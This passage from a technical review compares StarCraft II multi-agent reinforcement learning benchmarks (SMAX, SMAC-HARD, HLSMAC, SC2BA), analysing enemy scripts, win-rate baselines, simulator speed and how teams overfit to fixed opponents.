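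This reward suits a single team learning against a scripted opponent. If both sides learned with it, the game would not be zero-sum. Researchers who want a zero-sum game have to reward only the result or subtract the damage each side takes from its reward.

### What the simpler engine leaves out

The designers left out several mechanics of StarCraft II, and some teamwork went with them.

| Missing from SMAX | What teams no longer have to learn |
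|---|---|
| Protoss shields, which recharge after 10 seconds out of combat | Pulling a damaged unit back to recover while others draw fire |
| Zerg health regeneration | Buying time for wounded units |
| Medivac | Protecting a healer, choosing whom to heal, and deciding when to kill the enemy's healer |
| Colossus | Using, and avoiding, attacks that hit several units at once |
| Baneling | Spreading out before an explosion, and choosing when to set one off |

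Rutherford and colleagues give Protoss units extra health instead of shields, arguing that shields would rarely recharge during a single fight. That is plausible for a short clash but less convincing for SMAC's 3s_vs_5z, where the Stalkers have to kite for at least 100 steps (50 seconds). A Stalker's shields start to recharge after 20 steps without damage.

Regeneration is slow, at 0.38 hit points per second, and Rutherford and colleagues expect it to have little effect. But in a 6h_vs_8z battle lasting the full 75 seconds, each Hydralisk could recover about 28 hit points, more than half of a Marine's health.

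The SMAX paper lists only eight of SMAC's 14 scenarios, although it says that SMAX includes all of them. Four of the missing scenarios need a Colossus, a Medivac or Banelings. The other two are 2s_vs_1sc, which needs a Spine Crawler, and corridor, which depends on a narrow passage. As a result, only two of SMAC's six micro-trick scenarios remain, 3s_vs_5z and 6h_vs_8z, and kiting is the main skill in both. The missing scenarios include MMM2 and 2c_vs_64zg, two of the three maps that accounted for nearly all of QMIX's lead over VDN in 2019.

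### Three scripted enemies

SMAC sends enemy units to a fixed point with an attack-move order, which works only because the agents always start in the same place. SMACv2 randomizes the starting positions, so an enemy Zealot could walk to that point and find nobody there.

SMACv2's script therefore sends each enemy unit after the nearest agent, wherever that agent is on the map. The enemy always finds the agents, but it uses information that no agent has. A team can also exploit this script. Suppose a Zealot is between two Stalkers and slightly closer to the left one. It walks left, and that Stalker backs away. The right Stalker is now nearer, so the Zealot turns round, and that Stalker backs away too. The Zealot can spend much of the battle walking back and forth while both Stalkers shoot it.

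In SMAX, each enemy unit acts only on what it can observe itself. Rutherford and colleagues report that their rule for controlling these units still finds the agents effectively, and they call it less exploitable than the older scripts. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that uses SMAX, describes the rule as attacking the nearest visible opponent. If that is the whole rule, a unit with two agents in view could still switch back and forth between them.

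| | SMAC | SMACv2 | SMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no agent in view | Walks to a fixed point | Heads for the nearest agent | Searches with its own observations |
| Information beyond the unit's own view | The fixed point | Positions of all agents | None |
| Main weakness | Gives up on agents that run away | Switches between two agents at similar distances | May still switch between agents in view |
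| Could an agent follow the same rule? | Only partly, since the engine reacts for enemy units between decisions | No, it would need the global state | Yes |

All three are single fixed rules, and other researchers have since built more varied opponents.

### Copying the enemy to win half the battles

The last row of the table affects how to interpret scores. Rutherford and colleagues argue that a 50% win rate is always achievable because agents can copy SMAX's enemy exactly, and that any lower result is "a concrete failure to learn".

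The argument rests on symmetry. Let both sides follow the same rule. Call the agents' chance of winning p, the enemy's chance q, and the chance that nobody wins d. If exchanging the two sides leaves the probability of every starting situation unchanged, then p = q. The three chances add up to 1, so

p = (1 − d)/2.

The two armies don't have to be equal in each battle, as long as both sides draw their units and starting positions from the same distribution. The agents may get five Zerglings against five Zealots, provided that the reverse is just as likely. SMACv2's surround battles break this condition because the agents always start in the middle. Suppose half of all battles are surround battles, and a surrounded team wins 20% of them when both sides follow the same rule. Agents that copied the enemy's rule would then win 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35% of all battles. In SMAX, each side is surrounded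 equally often, so the average returns to 50%.

Draws lower this figure. If 4% of battles have no winner, a perfect copy wins 48%. The effect could be much larger on a map with fixed starts. If the two armies in 3s5z began in exactly mirrored positions, and the engine and the rule were both deterministic, each side would fire the same shots at the same time. Both armies would die on the same tick, and the copy would draw every battle. A small random difference in position or timing is enough to prevent this, but the example shows that symmetry guarantees equal chances of winning, not a 50% win rate.

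On 5m_vs_6m, the guarantee fails. If both armies stand in range and focus their fire on one target at a time, and each Marine dies after eight hits as in SMAC, the six Marines kill the last of the five on the twelfth volley. They have three left, one of them a single hit from death. An agent team that copied the enemy's rule would therefore lose nearly every time. The same objection applies to the other maps where the agents are outnumbered. On 6h_vs_8z, the armies also consist of different units, so symmetry cannot predict the result.

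Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) report win rates in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* that show how this changes the interpretation of a score. They trained each method for 10 million steps, with five runs per scenario. Their new method, GPAE, estimates how much each agent's action helped the team and reuses recent battles for training.

| Scenario | VDN | QMIX | MAPPO | GPAE | Does copying win half, apart from draws? |
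|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smacv2_5_units | 39.4 | 59.5 | 75.2 | 81.0 | yes |
| smacv2_10_units | 29.5 | 62.1 | 63.5 | 75.0 | yes |
| 5m_vs_6m | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 93.7 | no |
| 10m_vs_11m | 22.6 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 98.5 | no |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 87.3 | no |
| 6h_vs_8z | 96.1 | 75.3 | 99.0 | 99.5 | unknown |

*Win rates in per cent.*

VDN's 39.4% win rate on smacv2_5_units is a clear failure, because a copy of the enemy would win more often unless more than 21% of battles ended without a winner. COMA's 47.4% on smacv2_10_units is harder to judge, because a copy would win exactly as often if 5.2% of battles had no winner. Readers can't judge a score just below 50% unless researchers also report draws.

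MAPPO's 3.1% on 5m_vs_6m is poor because GPAE's 93.7% shows that a far better policy exists. The 50% line isn't a valid basis for that judgment on this scenario. Even where the line is valid, it is only a minimum standard, since a team at 50% may play no better than a simple script, and the best possible reply to that script could win nearly every battle.

SMAC has no such floor, and its scores don't carry over to SMAX maps of the same name. MAPPO won 89% of games on 5m_vs_6m and 84% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z in the 2021 experiments on SMAC, but about 3% on each in SMAX. The groups used different training settings, so the engine may not explain the whole drop. But Rutherford and colleagues also found 10m_vs_11m much harder in SMAX than in SMAC, and the kiting map 3s_vs_5z much easier, possibly in part because cooldowns are visible in SMAX.

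### How much faster

Rutherford and colleagues measured the simulators' speed with agents that chose random actions, so these figures include no learning. They used one Nvidia A100 GPU and a 64-core processor, and ran each environment for 1,000 steps in a row.

| Steps per second | StarCraft II, 1 copy | SMAX, 1 copy | SMAX, 100 copies | SMAX, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 83 | 540 | 45,000 | 2,700,000 |
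| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 150 | 11,000 | 190,000 |

On 2s3z, the fastest SMAX figure is about 32,500 times the StarCraft II figure, mostly because SMAX runs many battles in parallel. Per copy, SMAX is 6.5 times as fast. With 10,000 copies of 27m_vs_30m, each battle advances only 19 steps per second, which is slower than a single copy of StarCraft II. The comparison also leaves most of the processor's 64 cores idle. If each core ran a copy of StarCraft II at full speed, together they would produce about 5,300 steps per second on 2s3z, reducing SMAX's advantage to a factor of about 500.

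The speedup is smaller still during training, because the neural networks take time too. A single IPPO run on SMAX was up to 31 times as fast as one on SMAC. Rutherford and colleagues also report a 40,000-fold speedup on an older GPU, but that figure is for many training runs sharing the GPU.

A 31-fold speed-up is still enough to change how researchers work. In 2019, one SMAC run took 8 to 16 hours. On a newer GPU, training a team for 80 million steps took Osman and colleagues from about 10 minutes on 3m to two hours on smacv2_10_units. They therefore had time for ten runs per scenario and 2,048 battles per test. At a 50% win rate, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points with 2,048 battles, compared with nine with SMAC's usual 32.

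The gain differs between algorithms. In the tests by Rutherford and colleagues, PPO methods such as MAPPO took 10 minutes per run on average, while Q-learning methods such as QMIX took an hour. Q-learning stores past battles, which fill the GPU's memory, and it can't make good use of thousands of new battles that arrive at once. PPO also won more often. A fast simulator can thus favour one family of algorithms for practical reasons, and the gap between methods will be larger at equal training time than at equal numbers of steps.

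### One learning side in practice

SMAX allows both armies to learn, and Rutherford and colleagues suggest self-play as a possible use. But their list of recommended test environments includes SMAX only for cooperative teams, and three 2026 papers use it the same way, with one team learning and the other following the built-in script.

In one experiment on credit assignment, Kim and colleagues gave one of the three Marines in 3m a 5% chance of standing still instead of carrying out its chosen action. They then compared the credit each method gave that Marine with the credit it gave the other two. MAPPO uses one estimate for the whole team, so the difference was zero by design, while GPAE gave the idle Marine the least credit relative to its teammates. COMA also distinguished between the Marines better than MAPPO but won much less often, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its short-sighted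 estimates of future reward.

However, GPAE's success on 5m_vs_6m comes mostly from how it reuses recent battles, not from better credit. Its win rate there was 8.8% without reuse, and 34.5% with reuse but without the correction for how the agents' policies have changed since those battles. The full method won 93.1%, but raising one setting in the correction from 1.1 to 1.15 cut that to 39.4%.

Osman and colleagues tested whether a team can learn without any reward. Their method gives the agents a goal, an enemy army with zero total health, and trains them to choose actions that make this state more likely. Across six SMAX scenarios, it did about as well as IPPO with the usual damage reward. On smacv2_10_units, they also trained IPPO with each of three rewards, given for damage, for kills, or for the result alone. IPPO's performance varied far more between these rewards than the new method's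 did between three ways of describing the goal. An IPPO score in SMAX therefore depends heavily on the reward used in training, even when win rate is always the measure.

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, use SMAX to study exploration. Their method rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar situations, but holds this bonus back when it might hurt the team's results. They trained on four scenarios for 30 million steps, which took about an hour per run, and set a time limit of 128 steps on all four. SMAC allows 70 steps on 5m_vs_6m and 170 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, so teams had more time than in SMAC on the first map and less on the second.

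Son and colleagues report returns instead of win rates, scaled so that a random team scores 0 and a chosen reference value scores 1. These scores are suitable for comparing methods on one map. But the reference value differs between tasks, so a reader has to convert each score back to a raw return before using the even reward split to estimate how often the team won.

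## SMAC-HARD and HLSMAC: varied enemy scripts and scenarios that need a plan

A team that wins 98% of its battles against one enemy script may have learned only how to beat that script, and more battles against it can't show whether the team has learned to fight more generally. SMAC-HARD varies the script. HLSMAC sets up battles that a team should lose, however well it fights, unless it also follows a plan.

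Michalski and colleagues found that SMAC's enemy follows a single attack-move order, and trained teams exploit this. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tactic that many teams use to win on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The agents hide while the enemy walks to the agents' starting point. Some enemy Zealots get stuck there with nobody to attack, and the agents then kill them one at a time.

### Two rules for eleven marines

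To test how much the enemy's behaviour matters, Deng and colleagues wrote two rules for the enemy on 10m_vs_11m. Under one, the enemy marines focus their fire on the nearest agent, and under the other, they shoot the agent with the least health. In a third version, the environment picks one of the two rules at random.

The agents need opposite tactics against these rules. When enemies target the nearest unit, a badly wounded marine on the agents' team should step back behind a healthier teammate, as before. When enemies target the weakest unit, it should move forward and draw fire while its teammates shoot.

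The agents' observations don't include which rule the enemy is following. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paper that uses SMAC-HARD, lists 55 observation values and 12 actions for each agent on 5m_vs_6m, the same as in SMAC. The agents have to infer the rule from which marines are losing health. If the wounded marine is also the nearest, both rules lead to the same target, and the team can't tell which one applies until it pulls that marine back and sees whether the enemy keeps shooting at it.

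Deng and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO for 2 million steps with five seeds. Both algorithms won all or nearly all of their battles against either rule alone. When the enemy chose between the rules at random, QMIX won 36.9% of battles and MAPPO won 39.4%. The drop therefore comes from the variety rather than from a stronger enemy.

But not knowing the rule doesn't explain the whole drop. If the two rules are equally likely, a team that always plays its reply to the nearest-target rule would win nearly half its battles, even if it lost every battle against the other rule. Both algorithms did worse than that. Training on the mixture seems to have stopped them from learning even one of the two replies properly.

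### From an experiment to a benchmark

SMAC-HARD applies this idea to SMAC's 23 maps. Large language models wrote the enemy scripts. One model planned a strategy for each side, others turned the plans into Python code, and a critic studied simulated battles and suggested changes. Deng and colleagues kept an enemy script once the win rates settled. Users can edit the scripts and set the probability of each. The software also has a self-play mode in which a second team can learn to control the enemy units, as in the modified SMAC of Leroy and colleagues. In this mode, the enemy units have the same kind of observations and actions as the agents.

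Deng and colleagues also ran a black-box test, in which a team faces enemy scripts it never saw in training. They trained teams on the original SMAC for 10 million steps, then tested them on SMAC-HARD without further training.

| Scenario | QMIX: SMAC, 2M steps | QMIX: SMAC-HARD, 2M | QMIX: SMAC-HARD, 10M | QMIX: black-box | MAPPO: SMAC, 2M | MAPPO: SMAC-HARD, 2M | MAPPO: SMAC-HARD, 10M | MAPPO: black-box |
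|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 98 | 99 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 62 | 100 | 10 |
| 2s3z | 97 | 34 | 41 | 5 | 94 | 70 | 87 | 12 |
| 3s5z | 95 | 23 | 36 | 3 | 45 | 7 | 72 | 4 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 95 | 36 | 68 | 0 | 69 | 38 | 57 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 78 | 21 | 34 | 53 | 97 | 75 | 94 | 54 |
| MMM2 | 79 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Win rates in per cent, with five seeds for the trained results.*

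The 3m row is the clearest evidence of overfitting to a script. QMIX wins 99% of its battles against the new scripts when it trains against them, so they are no harder for it than the old enemy. But a QMIX team that trained only against the old enemy wins 1% of its battles against the new scripts.

On 2m_vs_1z, where two marines face one Zealot, the enemy is stronger. SMAC's Zealot turns on whichever marine is attacking it, so the marines can take turns shooting and keep it walking between them. The new Zealot stays with one marine, which has to keep retreating while the other shoots. None of the five algorithms compared won a battle, even after 10 million steps.

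Most of the other rows mix the effects of script variety and script strength. The language models refined the scripts through simulated battles, so many of the scripts are probably stronger than an attack-move order. To separate the two effects on a map such as 2s3z, researchers would need to train a team against each script alone, as Deng and colleagues did on 10m_vs_11m.

The varied enemy scripts also made training less stable. QPLEX won 99.6% of its battles on SMAC-HARD's 3m map after 2 million steps but 4.4% after 10 million. Deng and colleagues suggest that more variable returns can destabilize algorithms that use attention (a way for a network to weight its inputs), as QPLEX does.

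The black-box results need some caution because SMAC-HARD changes more than the enemy scripts. It also runs the maps in multiplayer mode and carries out both sides' orders in parallel. All four algorithms in that test scored exactly zero on 12 of the 23 maps, including maps where teams trained on the new scripts did well. Testing the old teams against the old attack-move order inside the new software would show how much of their failure comes from changes other than the scripts.

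Kiting carried over best to the new scripts. As the number of Zealots facing three Stalkers rises from three to four to five, MAPPO's black-box win rate rises from 41% to 45% to 54%, and QPLEX's from 36% to 51% to 86%. Deng and colleagues explain that a team can beat three Zealots by attacking aggressively but must learn strict kiting to beat five, and that kiting also works against the new scripts. With five Zealots (3s_vs_5z), QMIX's black-box win rate is 53%, higher than the 34% it reached after training against those scripts for 10 million steps. Training against one demanding enemy can thus produce a more general skill than training against varied ones, at least when the algorithm learns poorly from the mixture.

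### One battle, 189 enemies

Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, vary the enemy more systematically. They keep the armies in a SMAX scenario fixed and change five settings of the script:

- whether enemy units shoot at all;
- whether they shoot the closest agent, the weakest or a random one;
- whether they are persistent, which presumably means that they stay with a target;
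- whether they move towards the centre, towards the agents or at random;
- whether they pick the closest, weakest or a random agent as the target of their movement.

Enemies that shoot have 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 possible scripts. For enemies that don't shoot, only the two movement settings matter, which adds nine more scripts. The teams start about 15, 21 or 28 map units apart, so there are 63 × 3 = 189 configurations. The environment draws one before each battle and keeps it until the end.

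Kim and colleagues trained teams on 3, 10 or 30 configurations and tested them on held-out ones. They used five scenarios, 10 million steps and eight seeds per scenario. MAPPO+ctx is MAPPO with an added network that infers the current configuration from an agent's history. LEICA, their new method, also rewards actions whose direct effects, such as an agent's new position, influence what the enemy does next.

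| | 3 configurations: seen | 3 configurations: unseen | 10 configurations: seen | 10 configurations: unseen | 30 configurations: seen | 30 configurations: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 63.7 | 61.5 | 58.3 | 16.8 | 52.2 | 23.4 |
| MAPPO | 75.7 | 66.5 | 53.7 | 19.7 | 53.5 | 17.2 |
| MAPPO+ctx | 83.3 | 75.2 | 56.4 | 27.0 | 53.6 | 18.2 |
| LEICA | 94.9 | 89.4 | 76.1 | 55.1 | 63.5 | 33.9 |

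*Win rates in per cent, averaged over five scenarios.*

Recognising the enemy's script helps a team only a little, since it still has to learn how to respond. MAPPO+ctx beats MAPPO by one to nine points on unseen configurations, while LEICA beats MAPPO by 17 to 35 points.

The gap between seen and unseen enemies probably reflects the greater strength of the unseen enemies as well as their unfamiliarity, even though the armies never change. According to the published lists of configurations, enemies never shoot in five of the 30 training configurations, but they shoot in all ten test configurations. If MAPPO wins every battle against the harmless enemies, its win rate against the other 25 training configurations is about 44%, and the gap shrinks from 36 points to 27. The enemies are also persistent in nine of the ten test configurations, compared with 13 of the 30 training configurations,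 and the stubborn Zealot on 2m_vs_1z shows how much persistence can matter. Training a second team directly on the test configurations would show how hard they are once familiar.

Unfamiliarity still seems to matter, since a 27-point gap is large and an unseen enemy may differ from a training enemy in only one setting, such as where it moves.

### Frozen teams as opponents

Scripts vary only in ways their writers thought of. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) extends SMAC-HARD with enemy teams trained by VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, another value-based algorithm. These teams no longer learn, so each is a fixed opponent, but its tactics came from training, not from a designer. The opponents also include the built-in AI. In the "seen" test, agents face the same opponents as in training, and in the "unseen" test they face only new ones.

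The training method, SLICR, starts from a formula that specifies what a team should achieve and against which enemies. In one version, the team must learn a good reply to each enemy strategy, so its agents get an extra network that infers the enemy's strategy from their own observations. In the other, the team must learn a single strategy that works against all of them, and its agents don't have this network.

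| | 3m: seen | 3m: unseen | 2s3z: seen | 2s3z: unseen | 3s_vs_3z: seen | 3s_vs_3z: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reply to each enemy | 99 | 89 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 86 |
| One strategy for all | 96 | 87 | 98 | 92 | 98 | 87 |

*Median win rates in per cent over ten seeds.*

The two versions perform nearly equally, so a team hardly needs to adapt to these enemies. In a Google Research Football task, by contrast, the adaptive version scored 47 goals in 100 episodes against seen opponents, while the other version scored 12. The combat teams may have learned much the same habits even though different algorithms trained them, in which case the number of opponents is a poor measure of their variety.

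In the tests with separately learning agents on 3s_vs_3z, SLICR did much better than LIAM, an older method that learns to reconstruct other agents' observations and actions. SLICR won 100% of battles against seen enemies and about 80% against unseen ones, while LIAM won about 60% and 10%. But SLICR also derives its reward from the formula. Replacing that reward with an ordinary shaped one lowered its win rate against unseen enemies by up to 35 percentage points, so its lead doesn't come only from modelling the opponent.

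### Seven Zealots and a distant base

In all these experiments, the agents still win by killing the enemy army. In *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a team can win by destroying a building or keeping its own units alive for long enough. Its 12 StarCraft II scenarios are designed to require a plan and are based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a collection of Chinese proverbs about cunning tactics. The maps are about 80 by 80 units, compared with SMAC's usual 32 by 32, and have high ground, narrow passages and alternative routes. Units have abilities that SMAC left out. For example, Zerglings can burrow, and Sentries can create illusory soldiers or block a path with a force field.

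HLSMAC also uses the game's ordinary units instead of SMAC's modified ones, whose automatic responses Samvelyan and colleagues switched off. The ordinary units probably do some of the routine fighting without commands from the agents.

One scenario, wwjz, recreates an episode from 354 BC, when the state of Wei was besieging the capital of Zhao and Zhao's rescuers attacked Wei's capital to draw the besiegers away. In the game, eight Hellions (fast vehicles) and six Marines attack the agents' main building in the upper left of the map. The agents' seven Zealots start in the upper right. To win, the agents must keep their main building from being destroyed and either destroy the enemy's main building or kill every enemy unit.

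Walking straight to the rescue fails. Hong and colleagues tuned the distances so that the Zealots arrive too late, and the enemy force is likely to beat them in an open fight anyway. The plan that works has four steps:

1. The Zealots leave their own building undefended and walk to the enemy's.
2. Their approach sets off a trigger in the map, and every enemy unit breaks off its attack and heads home.
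3. The Hellions outrun the Marines, so the enemy force arrives in pieces.
4. The Zealots defeat each group as it comes.

A team can learn to carry out the plan without understanding it. If some agents wander close enough to the enemy building during exploration, they set off the trigger, and ordinary reinforcement can then teach the team to repeat the move. An agent that never gets there can't discover that the enemy would retreat.

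The final version of *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 algorithms with one seed each, then ran the nine most promising with three seeds. Training lasted 2 million steps. Only three algorithms won any battles in the wwjz scenario: dTAPE, a policy-gradient method, won 97%, RESZ won 53% and a variant of QMIX won 2%.

Across the 12 scenarios, nearly 80% of the combinations of algorithm and scenario had a win rate of zero, and in three scenarios no algorithm won a battle. dTAPE won at least 82% of its battles in five others.

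Some of those zeros are probably due to bad luck or short training. On a scenario about luring defenders away from their base, Qatten averaged 29% with a standard deviation of 41 points, which is consistent with one run at about 87% and two at zero. An algorithm tested with only one seed could easily have scored zero even if it would have won with another. In Deng and colleagues' tests, QMIX also won no games on SMAC's corridor map after 2 million steps, although it can solve that map with longer training and better settings.

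Language models did no better, winning only three of the 432 trials run by Hong and colleagues. The trials used four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and prompts with three levels of detail. The most detailed prompt included the expected solution, yet only one of its 144 trials succeeded. The models' orders passed through several rounds of translation between text and game commands, so the result can't separate poor planning from poor control.

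### Did the team follow the plan?

A win doesn't prove that the team used the stratagem. On adcc, 16 Zerglings are supposed to burrow and surprise the enemy base. RIIT, an algorithm from Hu and colleagues, won 88% of its battles there, but the replays show that it didn't follow the intended plan. HLSMAC therefore adds five measures to the win rate:

- **Target proximity** is the share of the team's units that come close to a critical target, such as the enemy's main building.
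- **Directional alignment** is the average of (v · t)/|t|², where v runs from a unit's starting point to its final position and t from its starting point to the target.
- **Ability use** counts how often units use special abilities per battle.
- **Target damage** is the damage to critical targets as a share of their health.
- **Unit survival** is the share of units still alive at the end.

A Zealot that starts 60 map units from the enemy building and ends the battle 45 units along the direct line to it has an alignment of 0.75. If it instead reaches the building, triggers the retreat and then chases the last Marine back to the Zealot's starting point, its alignment is 0, even though it carried out the plan.

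The ability-use count is more informative on gmzz, where three Supply Depots act as a gate. A human expert lowers them once to let the Zerglings in and raises them once to trap them, for a count of 2. The learning algorithms' counts ranged from 0 to 600 and the language models' from 18 to 78. GPT-5 often raised the gate immediately after lowering it. The count reveals aimless switching, but not whether two uses came at the right moment.

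Hong and colleagues also checked how well each measure predicts the win rate, using R², the share of the variation in win rates that the measure accounts for. R² was at least 0.6 in 40% of the measure-scenario combinations. On wwjz, R² for alignment reached 0.95, but this was based on only three algorithms, and three random points would give an R² at least that high about one time in seven. Target damage predicts wins on several maps, partly because destroying the target is one way to win. None of the five measures captures deception or timing, which many of the stratagems depend on.

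### Whose idea of strategy?

Hand-written scripts and stratagems reflect what their designers think good play looks like. In 2025, Hong and colleagues expected most methods to "fail inevitably unless they follow the stratagem", but RIIT's results on adcc show that they had overlooked at least one other way to win. The plan on wwjz also works only because the enemy always falls for the diversion. A better opponent might send the Marines home and let the Hellions finish destroying the building. A team that wins has learned to trigger the scripted response, but may have learned nothing about when a diversion would work against other opponents. SMAC-HARD and the 189 configurations have a milder form of the same problem, since their scores don't cover tactics that the script writers left out.

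But known scripts make it possible to explain failures. Deng and colleagues could trace every defeat on 2m_vs_1z to a Zealot that no longer changed targets. From the settings that Kim and colleagues published, readers can see that the unseen enemies were more dangerous as well as unfamiliar. Nobody can check a frozen QTRAN team this way, because its behaviour is spread over thousands of network weights. When SLICR's win rate falls from 100% to 86%, the cause could be a new tactic, better aim or something else.

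This reply is convincing for diagnosis, because if a team loses only to enemies that target its weakest unit, researchers know what to fix. It doesn't support the broader claim that a team has learned to fight. Teams can overfit to any fixed set of scripts, and the black-box test is no longer black-box once researchers start tuning their algorithms on its results.

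## StarCraft II Battle Arena: learning algorithms on both sides

Every opponent in SMAC-HARD's tests was fixed before training began, so a team could learn to exploit its tactics and keep doing so. An opponent that also learns can change its tactics when they stop working. SMAX and SMAC-HARD allow learning opponents, but their published experiments nearly all use fixed ones. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind AgentMixer) makes battles between two learning teams the main test, in an environment called the StarCraft II Battle Arena (SC2BA).

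### A forerunner from 2019

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2019) had already released *Arena*, a toolkit with three StarCraft II combat scenarios for two learning teams. In the first, each side has five Immortals, which shoot from a distance. In the second, each side has three Immortals and two Zealots. The third draws one to five units of each of five Zerg types for every battle.

Arena's units have fewer choices than SMAC's. In the Immortal battles, a unit can move in eight directions or attack the nearest enemy, so it never picks a target. The policy receives one grid showing the health, shields and cooldowns of both armies, whereas each SMAC agent has only its own limited view. Arena can also translate observations and actions separately for each team, which lets teams trained on different inputs fight each other.

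Wang and colleagues trained their teams in self-play against past copies of themselves. They saved the policy after every 100 training batches and tested each saved version in 100 battles against a hit-and-run script. The win rate kept rising. A win rate against equally good copies could not have shown this progress, because it stays near 50% however skilled the team becomes.

### Making the two sides equal

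When two algorithms fight each other, an unfair starting position helps one and hurts the other, whereas it affects all algorithms alike if they fight the same script. Li and colleagues therefore set three rules for battles between algorithms.

- **Equal forces:** both teams have the same units.
- **Point-symmetric starts:** if a red unit starts 10 map units west and 2 north of the centre, its blue counterpart starts 10 east and 2 south.
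- **Mirrored views:** both teams observe the battle from the same perspective, so an enemy straight ahead looks the same to either side.

The second rule matters because formation alone can decide a small battle. After watching many replays, Li and colleagues found that three marines standing side by side usually beat three standing one behind another. The front marine in a column comes into range first and faces all three opponents alone.

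The third rule also lets one policy play either side, because views are mirrored and move orders are flipped to match. Without it, the red team would have to learn that the enemy is in the east, and the same policy would walk away from the fight when it played blue.

Together, the rules give two copies of the same policy equal chances of winning. One algorithm can still be better tuned than the other, and differences in tuning decided many of the comparisons on SMAC.

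### Why a draw costs both teams

At each step, an SC2BA team earns reward for damaging and killing enemies and loses reward when its own units take damage or die. If these gains and losses have equal weights, the two teams' rewards sum to zero at each step. In the two-team version of SMAC by Leroy and colleagues, by contrast, both teams collected reward just by shooting at each other.

The losing team receives a penalty at the end of the battle. If time runs out while both teams have units alive, both receive a penalty.

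SMAC counts a timeout as a defeat for the agents only. If both teams were learning, that rule would give the other team a reason to hide until time ran out. Giving both teams zero for a draw would instead let the weaker team escape a likely defeat by running away.

A small calculation shows how the penalty helps. Suppose that a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw −c to each team, and that a team wins a share p of the battles it fights and loses the rest. Fighting then has an expected reward of 2p − 1, and running away has a reward of −c. Fighting is better when

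p > (1 − c)/2.

With c = 0, a team should fight only if it expects to win more than half the time, so in any uneven match the weaker side does better to run. With c = 0.5, a team should fight whenever its chance of winning exceeds 25%. With c = 1, a draw is as bad as a defeat, so running is never better than fighting.

The penalty reduces the teams' combined reward by 2c when they draw, so the game is no longer zero-sum and both teams share an interest in avoiding one. A team's average reward is also no longer a simple measure of how often it wins.

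### Eight algorithms in pairs

In SC2BA's paired mode, one algorithm controls each team and both keep learning. Li and colleagues tested five algorithms based on Q-values (IQL, VDN, QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN) and three that train policies directly (COMA, DOP and FOP). FOP learns a joint policy that splits into one policy per agent.

The experiments used seven symmetric scenarios: 3m, 8m, 25m, 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and MMM. In MMM, each side has one Medivac, two Marauders and seven Marines. Each training run lasted 10 million steps, with five runs per case, and each test consisted of 32 battles. Eight algorithms make 36 pairings if each also plays itself, so the full set would take 36 × 7 × 5 = 1,260 training runs.

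An algorithm's score in a scenario is the average of its median win rates against all eight opponents, including itself. DOP and QMIX had the best results overall. For most of training, DOP led in four scenarios and QMIX in two.

The gaps between algorithms grew with the number and variety of units. Most scores were close together in 3m. DOP and QMIX finished nearly level in 8m and 2s3z, but DOP had a large lead in 25m and MMM. FOP did well in 3s5z and 1c3s5z and badly in 25m.

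The 8m and 3s5z scenarios both have eight units a side, so they are useful to compare. In 3s5z, some algorithms clearly win and others clearly lose, which suggests that mixed armies make cooperation harder to learn.

Team size is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues argue that larger teams need more complicated cooperation, which exposes the weaker algorithms. But luck may also matter less in a large battle, so the same small difference in skill could produce a larger difference in win rate. In 3m, one marine that comes into range a moment early can decide the result, while in 25m such accidents partly cancel out.

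Li and colleagues also conclude that policy-based methods do better in the hard scenarios. DOP's results fit this conclusion, as do FOP's in two of the four hard scenarios. But COMA is also policy-based, and it was the weakest of the eight methods.

### When one team rises, another must fall

Scores fluctuated throughout training, and none settled near 100% as they do on SMAC. Policy-based methods tended to start well and then decline, while value-based methods improved. Li and colleagues think this improvement suggests that value-based methods adapt better to a changing opponent.

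The scoring method limits how much these curves can show. Let w_ij be algorithm i's win rate against algorithm j, and d_ij the share of their battles that end in a draw. Every battle that i wins is one that j loses, so

w_ij + w_ji = 1 − d_ij.

The average win rate over all 64 combinations must therefore be half the average share of battles that don't end in a draw. If 4% of battles are draws, the eight scores average 48%, however well the teams play. (Taking medians across runs can shift this slightly.) When the value-based scores rise, the policy-based scores have to fall unless draws become rarer. The two trends may therefore be a single change, and the win rates can't show whether QMIX got better or COMA got worse.

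Including each algorithm's battles against itself also pulls the scores towards 50%. An algorithm that won every battle against the other seven would average (7 × 100 + 50)/8 = 93.75%, and one that lost them all would average 6.25%.

A flat win-rate curve is just as ambiguous. If two evenly matched teams each gain 300 Elo points, they still win half their battles against each other, as they would if neither had learned anything.

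Two teams can also keep adapting without improving. Suppose red learns to shoot the nearest enemy, and blue learns to pull its wounded marines back behind healthy ones. Red then switches to shooting the weakest enemy, so blue starts sending wounded marines forward to draw fire, and red does better by shooting the nearest enemy again. Win rates change with each switch, but after a full cycle both teams are using the same tactics as before.

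SC2BA's fluctuations could come from cycles like this, from progress or from unstable training. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by saving copies of each team at intervals during training and testing its final version against its earlier ones, or by using an outside opponent as Wang and colleagues did.

### Nine frozen opponents

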